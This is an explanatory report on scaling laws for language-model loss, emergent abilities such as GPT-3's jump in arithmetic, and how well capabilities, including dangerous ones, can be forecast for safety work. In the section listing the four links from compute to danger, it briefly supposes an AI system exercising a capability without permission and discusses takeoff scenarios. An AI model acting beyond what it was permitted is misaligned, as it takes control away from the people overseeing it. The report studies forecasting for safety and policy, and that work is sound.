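# Smooth scaling laws, emergent abilities and the predictability of AI capabilities, 2020 to 2022

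## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that the prediction error of such models, called loss, fell along a smooth curve as researchers used more computation to train them. AI laboratories and people who study the risks of AI concluded from such curves that the models' capabilities, including dangerous ones, would also arrive predictably. Two papers then gave reasons to doubt that inference: *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI laboratory Anthropic, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Google. The question in this report is whether smooth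 loss implies that dangerous capabilities arrive smoothly, and the answer depends on the technical meanings of several of those words.

### Loss

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their training text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. During training, the model receives a passage and, at each position, assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns input into output) so that the token that actually follows would get slightly more probability next time. The model gets no separate lessons on what a sum or a question is, and whatever it learns about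 them, it learns because this helps it predict the next token.

Loss is the average error of these guesses. For a single token it equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes the test item "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____." Suppose a model has read as far as "visit" and the text continues "her friend Bob." The invented probabilities below show the arithmetic.

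| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| her | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| friend | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Bob | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| . | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.86 |

Papers sometimes report the loss in other units. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.4, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in an even choice among 2.4 tokens. Bits per character is the total loss converted to base-2 logarithms and divided by the number of characters in the text. The four tokens above take up sixteen characters, including spaces, which gives about 0.31. Lower is better on all of these measures.

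For comparison, a model that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the earlier text does not fully determine what comes next. For example, Alice's friend might have been called Carol.

Researchers measure loss on text kept out of training and average it over many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens. Because of this averaging, a model can learn something specific while its loss hardly changes. If a better model raised the probability of "Bob" from 0.4 to 0.8, the loss on that token would drop by 0.69, but the average over a 1,024-token passage would drop by less than 0.001.

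### Compute and scale

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Running the model on a token takes about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ operations.

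Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute, taken together. The three usually grow together, so people speak loosely of "larger" models, but there are exceptions. Wei and colleagues give the example of two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but took a similar amount of compute to train, so Gopher is larger when measured by parameters, but the two are about the same size when measured by training compute.

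A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that gives the loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. The formulas of 2020 are power laws, which appear as straight lines when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. Each step along the compute axis multiplies compute by a fixed factor, such as ten, so a line that looks gentle can cover very large changes in spending.

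### Capabilities and how people test for them

A capability is something a model can do when properly asked, such as adding three-digit numbers. A downstream task is any task other than the next-token prediction the model was trained on. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, combines 57 tests on subjects from mathematics to law. Its multiple-choice questions have four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%.

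A next-token predictor can take such a test because a question is text and an answer is a continuation of it. For most multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 assign a probability to each option and compared them. For open questions, the model writes an answer and the scorer checks it against a reference. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right. A model that answers 631 for 347 + 285 scores zero, the same as a model that answers with an unrelated word, although 631 is only one digit away from the correct 632.

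A model can fail a test because the question doesn't make clear what form the answer should take. For example, a model that has to fill the blank after "Alice went to visit her friend" could reasonably continue with "in hospital," and the test would mark it wrong, although nothing in the text indicates that the answer must be a single final word. Few-shot prompting deals with this by placing a few worked examples before the question to show what kind of answer is expected. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. The method is called one-shot prompting when the input has one example and zero-shot when it has only an instruction. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, unlike fine-tuning, the older approach, which trains the model further on thousands of examples of the task.

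A score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so the same model can seem to have a capability with one prompt and lack it with another.

Wei and colleagues use the term emergent ability for an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. For few-shot prompting, they call an ability emergent if models score at the level of guessing up to a certain scale and well above that level at larger scales.

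### Takeoff, and the use of a forecast

Interest in how AI capabilities arrive predates the scaling laws and comes largely from an argument about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. On the fast view, AI has limited effects on the world until one small group makes a breakthrough, leaving everyone else little time to respond. On the slow view, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), progress accelerates continuously, and before anyone builds a very powerful system, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already changes a great deal. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Christiano's economic test for slow takeoff, which is that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky,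 who writes about AI risk, disagreed with Christiano.

"Slow" is a misleading word for what Christiano had in mind, because gradual progress can still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on the same blog, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to its neighbours but the slope is steep. The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicts that progress will be gradual but take only about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Smoothness is also different from predictability. Water boils abruptly, but at a known temperature. An ability that appeared suddenly would cause much less trouble if someone could predict the scale at which it would appear.

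A forecast of a model's abilities has commercial value for a laboratory because it makes the return on an expensive training run less uncertain. It also has value for safety. If a laboratory knew that a model trained with ten times its present compute would be able to break into computer networks unaided, it could write the tests, secure the model and try out safeguards before the training run began. That preparation is much harder if smaller models show no sign of the ability, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that studies of harm in small models may not reflect what happens in larger ones. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a plain-language memo on the paper of the same name, treats this as a reason for empirical safety research, which examines the models themselves.

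Governments face a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), prepared with help from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Reliable forecasts of capabilities would ease this dilemma considerably. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no consensus on how to make such forecasts.

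### Four links from compute to danger

The inference from smooth curves to a foreseeable arrival of dangerous capabilities (those that could cause severe harm if someone misused them, or if a system exercised them without permission) has four links:

1. Compute predicts loss.
2. Loss predicts average benchmark performance.
3. Average performance predicts a specific ability.
4. A specific ability in tests predicts danger in the world.

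Each link can hold while the next fails, and the sections that follow test them.

The link from compute to loss is the most mathematical of the four, but it is still an extrapolation. A formula fitted to one range of compute may not hold outside it. Kaplan and colleagues note that their curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Even if the formula predicts loss perfectly, a falling loss might not reflect any improvement that people care about. Brown and colleagues raise this worry about their own results, noting that a model might improve its predictions by picking up spurious details of its training text. A model could, for example, get steadily better at predicting the boilerplate at the foot of web pages and no better at answering questions. Only testing can establish whether test scores rise as loss falls.

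Averages can also hide sudden changes on single tasks. Suppose that a model's score on one of MMLU's 57 tests rose from 25% to 80% while the other 56 scores stayed the same. If all the tests count equally, the overall average would rise by less than one percentage point, and a graph of it would show nothing unusual. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, which varies far more from day to day than seasonal averages do. They use the phrase "smooth general capability scaling" for the first two links together, a predictable loss and a rough relation, on average, between loss and performance. In a footnote they add that the phrase does not imply smooth scaling on any particular task, or that the tasks people usually measure are the only ones that matter. An average can only include abilities for which someone has written a test.

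The last link is between benchmark scores and real-world effects, and scores can mislead in both directions. A model may do well on written questions about hacking but fail against a real network, or it may fail a test because of a clumsy prompt and later succeed for a user who writes a better one. Harm also depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards are in place, neither of which a benchmark score measures. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes a passage from the 2026 international report that describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

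If a smooth fall in loss did not imply a gradual gain in capabilities, the loss curve would give no reason to expect dangerous capabilities to arrive gradually. They might still do so for other reasons.

### The order of events

- **January 2020:** Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws for language-model loss.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI describes GPT-3, the largest of eight models that it trained in order to compare performance across sizes.
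- **February 2022:** Anthropic publishes the paper by Ganguli and colleagues.
- **June 2022:** BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks, appears, as does the survey of emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote the scaling-law paper, the GPT-3 paper and Anthropic's paper on predictability and surprise. Some of the earliest published doubts about predicting capabilities from the loss curve therefore came from the researchers who had published that curve.

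## Training experiments: how smoothly loss falls with compute

Researchers knew before 2020 that neural networks make fewer errors, in a regular way, as their training grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu tested machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Error followed a power law in all four, but no theory explained how steep the curves were. Kaplan and colleagues then focused on language models and measured the effects of parameters, data and compute separately.

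### The experiments of 2020

The training text was about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, and ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts leave out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, because the trend was much cleaner without them.

To measure the effect of size, the researchers trained models of different sizes on all the text until further training hardly helped. For data, they trained one model design on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer fell. For compute, they found which model size reached the lowest loss with a given number of operations. Most runs used the same batch size (the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates), which was not always the most efficient, so they corrected the compute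 figures for this.

All three sets of results fitted power laws. In the formulas below, ^ means "to the power of".

| Factor | Formula for the loss | Ten times as much multiplies the loss by |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 0.84 |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 0.80 |
| Compute (C) | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 0.89 |

The formulas for parameters and data apply when nothing else limits the model, and the formula for compute applies when developers divide their compute optimally between model size and training text. The unit of compute is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls, while the large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

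With a compute exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A thousand times the compute multiplies it by about 0.71. The formula gives these values:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.20 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same 11%, so the points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. But the absolute reductions get smaller, and each takes ten times as much extra compute as the one before. The first reduction, of 0.29, takes 9 extra petaflop/s-days, while the last, of 0.20, takes 9,000. Halving the loss would require about a million times the compute.

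The compute trend held over a hundred-million-fold range, and it hardly depended on the shape of the network. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell almost in parallel. The one visible irregularity was a lump in the compute curve where the best model changes from one layer to two. Kaplan and colleagues left the one-layer networks out of the fit.

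### Where the first laws had to break down

Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their data, but they calculated that their laws could not all remain true. Their recipe for efficient training put most of any extra compute into larger models and used less than twice as much text for ten times the compute. The data law sets a minimum loss for a given amount of text. When the text grows this slowly, that minimum falls more slowly than the loss the compute law predicts, so the predicted loss eventually drops below the minimum.

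Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing point at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7. They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and said the point was still many orders of magnitude away. Within months, however, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about a third of that compute. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might also mark where a transformer has learned all the reliable information that text contains.

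That conjecture concerns the unavoidable part of the loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), by Tom Henighan and colleagues, included this part in the formula and extended the work to images, video and mathematics. In each domain, the researchers estimated it and subtracted it from the loss. The remainder, which they called the reducible loss, followed a power law in compute.

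When loss has a floor, a small drop in total loss can remove a large share of the avoidable error. Suppose that 1.5 of the loss in the table above were unavoidable. The last step, from 1.88 to 1.68, would reduce the total loss by only 11% but cut the avoidable error by more than half, from 0.38 to 0.18.

### Chinchilla and the cost of a wrong recipe

Kaplan and colleagues had also advised that, with ten times the compute, developers should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this pattern. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as the smaller GPT-3.

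Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reexamined this advice at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. As the budget grew, the best size and the best amount of text grew in almost equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the best model should therefore be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text.

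Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the final loss is lower if the learning rate has come down by the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every length of training, and took the loss of shorter runs from the middle of longer ones, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to be short would have reached a lower loss, so this distorted the comparison between larger models and longer training. Hoffmann and colleagues then compared the two recipes directly at a budget of 10²¹ operations. Their 2.8 billion-parameter model finished with a lower loss than the 4.7 billion-parameter model that the older recipe called for.

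They also fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the estimated unavoidable loss, the middle term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the last term is the penalty for a limited number of training tokens. The formula makes it easy to see what was wrong with Gopher. To test the new recipe, DeepMind used about as much compute as Gopher had taken to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

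| Part of the predicted loss | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Limited parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total (rounded) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher had so many parameters that adding more would have reduced its loss only slightly, and most of its avoidable loss came from too little training text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection of text and on most benchmarks.

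The curve was smooth both before and after this correction. A good fit shows that models trained in a certain way fall on one curve, but not that this was the best way to train them. For two years, developers had a well-fitting law that led them to build oversized models, and anyone who used it to forecast what Gopher's compute budget could achieve would have guessed too low. For safety, guessing too low is more worrying than guessing too high, because a better training method can reach a given loss with less compute than the forecast assumed.

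The Chinchilla results also have weaknesses. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they found a slight curve in what should have been a straight line, so small models gave different projections from larger ones. They estimated the best balance between model size and training text in three ways, which gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Extrapolation magnifies these small differences. For a model of GPT-3's size, the recommended amount of text ranges from 3.7 trillion to 12 trillion tokens. The loss floor of 1.69 also does not confirm the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues had calculated, because the two teams used different texts and split them into tokens differently.

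### How reliable the fits are

Recent work supports the claim that loss is predictable, but it also shows that predicting it takes care. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports one of the cleanest tests. Researchers fitted a scaling law to models of particle-collision data, using only runs with fewer than 10¹⁹ operations, and then trained five more models. The predictions of their losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

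The form of the equation matters a great deal, because a power law without a floor can seem to fit the available data well and still predict far too low a loss for the next larger model. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a test on Pythia, a public family of language models. A power law without a floor, fitted to the smaller models, predicted a loss for the 12 billion-parameter model that was 0.50 too low. Adding a floor cut the average error on a held-out test of word prediction from about 22% to 6% for one version of the models, and to 10% for another.

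The floor is hard to estimate because researchers have to infer it from models whose losses are still far above it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent widens the range of possible losses as the forecast moves further from the pilot runs, and that uncertainty about the floor widens it more. Changing the training data or method can also produce a different curve.

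Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that some scaling laws appear only with extensive tuning. They fitted laws to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters, and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no law appeared. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. Among the smallest models, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters.

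Tuning may also help explain why the 2020 and 2022 papers disagree. Lourie and colleagues cite later work by Porian and colleagues, who traced the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters, how they raised the learning rate at the start of training, and whether they tuned their settings separately for each model size. If so, the learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed does not fully explain the disagreement.

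A smooth published curve therefore shows models near their best achievable loss, after researchers have removed much of the variation in ordinary training. Nobody has a settled theory of when such a curve should continue. Kaplan and colleagues said that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust their laws, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question.

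### Reinforcement learning

Next-token prediction is now only the first stage of training for the most capable models. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that score well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that OpenAI increased compute for this stage more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. A scaling law that covers only next-token prediction leaves out a growing part of what determines a model's abilities.

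Khatri and colleagues looked for a comparable law in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They measured the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at mathematics problems that end in the right answer. A pass rate cannot rise above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. For the recipe Khatri and colleagues recommend, B was about 2. At that value, a model has made 1% of its gain at a tenth of C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so nearly all the improvement falls within a hundredfold range of compute. The curve is smooth, but someone who saw only its flat beginning would struggle to predict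 when the climb would start. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because the fits were more stable without them.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts reach only two or three times beyond the data and cover the remainder of a run already under way. Forecasting how a larger model would respond to reinforcement learning before anyone trains it is harder, and Khatri and colleagues leave laws that cover model size and earlier training to future work.

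The ceiling also depended on the recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings and fell behind with more. As with Chinchilla, researchers can learn little from one recipe's curve about how well a better recipe could do.

The held-out problems used for the forecast came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues found that performance on other mathematics tests generally improved too, but not always. In runs that processed few problems at a time, scores on the other tests stopped rising early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

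Later studies have found similar regularities, with similar limits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that both the S-shaped curve and a simpler formula, in which performance rises by a constant amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, fit very closely. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports successful predictions over up to a hundredfold increase in compute in two video-game environments. Elo ratings, best known from chess, were much more predictable there than the average number of points the system earned in a game.

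In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower loss after next-token training solved more problems after reinforcement learning, and the correlation strengthened as the researchers used more compute for reinforcement learning. The correlations ranged from −0.93 to −0.99. This suggests that loss remains a useful guide when developers give every model the same further training. It is a weaker guide across models from different developers because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out, later training can change performance substantially without any change in the compute used for next-token training.

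### From predictable loss to unknown abilities

The evidence for the first link, from compute to loss, is good. Researchers varied the scale of training themselves and measured the loss, over a very wide range and in several kinds of data. A laboratory that keeps its training recipe fixed, tunes it carefully and does not extrapolate too far can expect to forecast its next model's loss reasonably accurately.

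Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability," so a forecast of loss might not show what the model could do. They compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly without indicating which technologies are behind the growth.

The usual way to predict a model's score on a task is to forecast its average loss and then convert that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the second step separately by using the true future loss instead of a forecast. The predictions on 66 tasks were still wrong by 3.56 percentage points on average. They then trained a neural network to make the same predictions from the model's earlier scores and the probabilities it gave to individual tokens. This network's average error was only 1.99 points, even though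 it did not have the future loss. The average loss evidently leaves out information about what the model was learning.

Loss and ability are still related. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size and design. But Lourie and colleagues add that those capabilities can be hard to know in advance. A laboratory could therefore predict the loss of its next model correctly without knowing what the model will be able to do.

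## GPT-3's benchmark scores and the forecasts built on such curves

OpenAI trained GPT-3 at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to find out whether task scores would improve as regularly as loss. Each model trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues found that over another hundredfold increase in compute, loss stayed close to the power law that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. The task scores were less uniform, and forecasters soon began to extrapolate them.

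### What the eight models could do

On most tasks, GPT-3's scores rose fairly smoothly with model size. Brown and colleagues averaged the scores on 42 accuracy-based benchmarks, and the average rose steadily, faster with few-shot than with zero-shot prompts. They warned that this average was not a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself.

Larger models generated news articles that were harder to tell from real ones, an ability that could be misused. Brown and colleagues showed people short articles, some real and some generated, and asked which ones a machine had written. About 80 people judged the output of each model. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the fall came between the smallest model and the next smallest, at 61%, and accuracy then declined slowly and unevenly.

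Scores on other tasks followed quite different patterns. The table gives few-shot scores in per cent. SuperGLUE combines eight tests of language understanding. In the symbol-insertion task, the model has to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n".

| Parameters | SuperGLUE average | Symbol insertion | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 50.2 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
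| 350 million | 56.2 | 0.28 | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 56.8 | 2.19 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 60.0 | 4.18 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 64.3 | 6.61 | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 63.6 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 66.9 | 27.3 | 55.5 | 8.40 |
| 175 billion | 73.2 | 67.2 | 100.0 | 80.4 |

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition stayed below 1% for models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, then reached 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The scores of the six smallest models gave little reason to expect the largest model's result.

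The data can't establish that the final jump was as sudden as it looks in the table, because the last step multiplies the number of parameters by about 13, while each earlier step multiplies it by between 1.7 and 2.8. OpenAI reported no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the results don't show how steeply addition improved within that range. Two-digit addition is better evidence of an abrupt change, because accuracy rose from 12% to 56% when the model only doubled in size.

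Scores on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another also stayed flat across most model sizes. On the first, RTE, only the largest model did convincingly better than guessing. On the second, ANLI, all the smaller models scored about 33%, which is chance for a question with three options. The largest model closed almost half the gap between chance and the best existing system on the hardest round of questions. Scores on some other tasks hardly improved with size. For example, no model could reliably reverse the letters of a word, and GPT-3 succeeded only 0.44% of the time.

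### Why addition jumped

Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so GPT-3 was not simply remembering the sums. Its wrong answers often came from mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. Part of the jump may come from exact-match scoring, which gave no credit for a nearly correct sum.

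Another possible explanation is the way GPT-3's tokenizer splits numbers. It may turn one four-digit number into a single token and another into two or three pieces that break in different places. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, lists this unpredictable splitting among the reasons for GPT-3's poor results on large numbers, and also reports that models do better on numbers that appear often in text. To add column by column, a model first has to learn which digits each token stands for. If that is the hard part, scores would stay near zero until a model had learned it and then rise quickly, while models that receive each digit as a separate token should improve more smoothly and succeed at a smaller size.

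An experiment with GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, supports part of this. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums with the numbers split into digits. The fine-tuned model did very well on four- and five-digit addition, where GPT-3 had scored about 25% and 10%. But splitting the numbers in GPT-3's prompt, without further training, gave worse results than OpenAI's original test. Finding out whether separate digits would have smoothed GPT-3's curve would require retraining the whole family of models with a different tokenizer.

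The scrambled-word tasks suggest that tokens are not the whole explanation. Brown and colleagues point out that their models had to break up tokens to rearrange letters, just as they did with digits. Yet few-shot scores for restoring words with cycled letters, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", rose gradually from 5% in the smallest model to 38% in the largest.

### Finnveden's extrapolations

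In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used the GPT-3 scores to estimate how much compute a model would need to come close to the maximum on such benchmarks. He first put the benchmarks on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a test with four options and a maximum of 95%, for example, a score of 60% becomes 0.5, because it is halfway between chance and the maximum. Finnveden set the maximum partly by judgement. Where human scores existed, he put it about 5% above them, and for translation he guessed.

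He then plotted the normalised scores against loss instead of model size. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which was more than was efficient for the small ones. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, so a trend line fitted against size would have understated the benefit of scaling up efficiently. Plotting against loss avoids this problem if models with equal loss do equally well on tasks, however they reached that loss. Finnveden called this the crucial assumption of his method.

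To extend the trends, he fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to the scores. A standard S-shaped curve has the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x rises as the logarithm of the loss falls, x₀ is the point at which the score reaches one half, and k is the steepness. Finnveden noted that it is hard to tell from noisy data where such a curve will bend unless there are many points after the bend. He had few, so he treated the lines and the curves as two rough guesses. In the last step, he used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to convert the loss into the model size, data and compute needed to reach it.

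GPT-3 performed roughly as the smaller models' results suggested it would. Finnveden estimated that near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute, and that 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much would more likely than not be enough. He expected steady improvement across a wide range of tasks and thought it less likely than before that scaling alone would bring a great surprise.

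Arithmetic, scrambled words and ANLI did not fit the pattern. Finnveden drew no straight line for any of them and also left ANLI out of the S-shaped fits. He took the sudden gains in arithmetic and unscrambling as a sign that these were narrow tasks, easy to get right once a model had learned the trick. He acknowledged that further scaling might bring surprises if economically or socially important tasks were similarly narrow.

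His choice of average affected how smooth the result looked. Ten of the benchmarks tested arithmetic, so an average that weighted every benchmark equally accelerated sharply at the largest model. Finnveden instead gave each category of task equal weight, which removed most of the acceleration, though both averages are defensible.

### How the extrapolations turned out

Finnveden added Google's PaLM to his graphs in 2022, and PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in 2023. He found that PaLM-2 fit the earlier trend about as well as PaLM had, and that both new models were roughly on trend where he could check them.

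GPT-4's average score was on trend, but forecasts for individual benchmarks were wrong in both directions. OpenAI had published scores on only four of the benchmarks that Finnveden was following. GPT-4 did better than expected on grade-school science, worse on pronoun reference and on reading comprehension with arithmetic, and as well as expected on common sense about everyday events. Several of these scores were already near the maximum, which left little room for the forecasts to be wrong.

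The checks were also imprecise because Finnveden did not know the training compute of either new model. He relied on figures leaked to the press for PaLM-2 and on an outside estimate for GPT-4. By then he had also refitted the curves to include PaLM and replaced the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues with those from the Chinchilla paper. Under the newer formulas, the same scores required less compute, so the forecast rate of progress rose without any new test results.

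### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI could make a stricter test because it knew how it was training GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts from smaller models trained in a similar way. For the first, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used this curve to predict the model's final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training set, and the prediction was very accurate.

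The second forecast concerned pass rates on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short programs. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell approximately as a power law:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. With natural logarithms, a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts contributes 6.9 to this average, and one it solves once in a hundred contributes 4.6. The logarithm therefore shows early progress that a normal benchmark score would hide, since both rates look close to zero as percentages.

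OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted after the results are known, because OpenAI could have been wrong in public. But the method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, given enough attempts, because a model that never succeeds provides no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI's success therefore shows that a laboratory can forecast how reliably a model will do something that smaller models already do occasionally, but not whether it will gain an ability that smaller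 models lack entirely. This limit matters for safety, and the 15 problems that OpenAI left out are the closest to such new abilities. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

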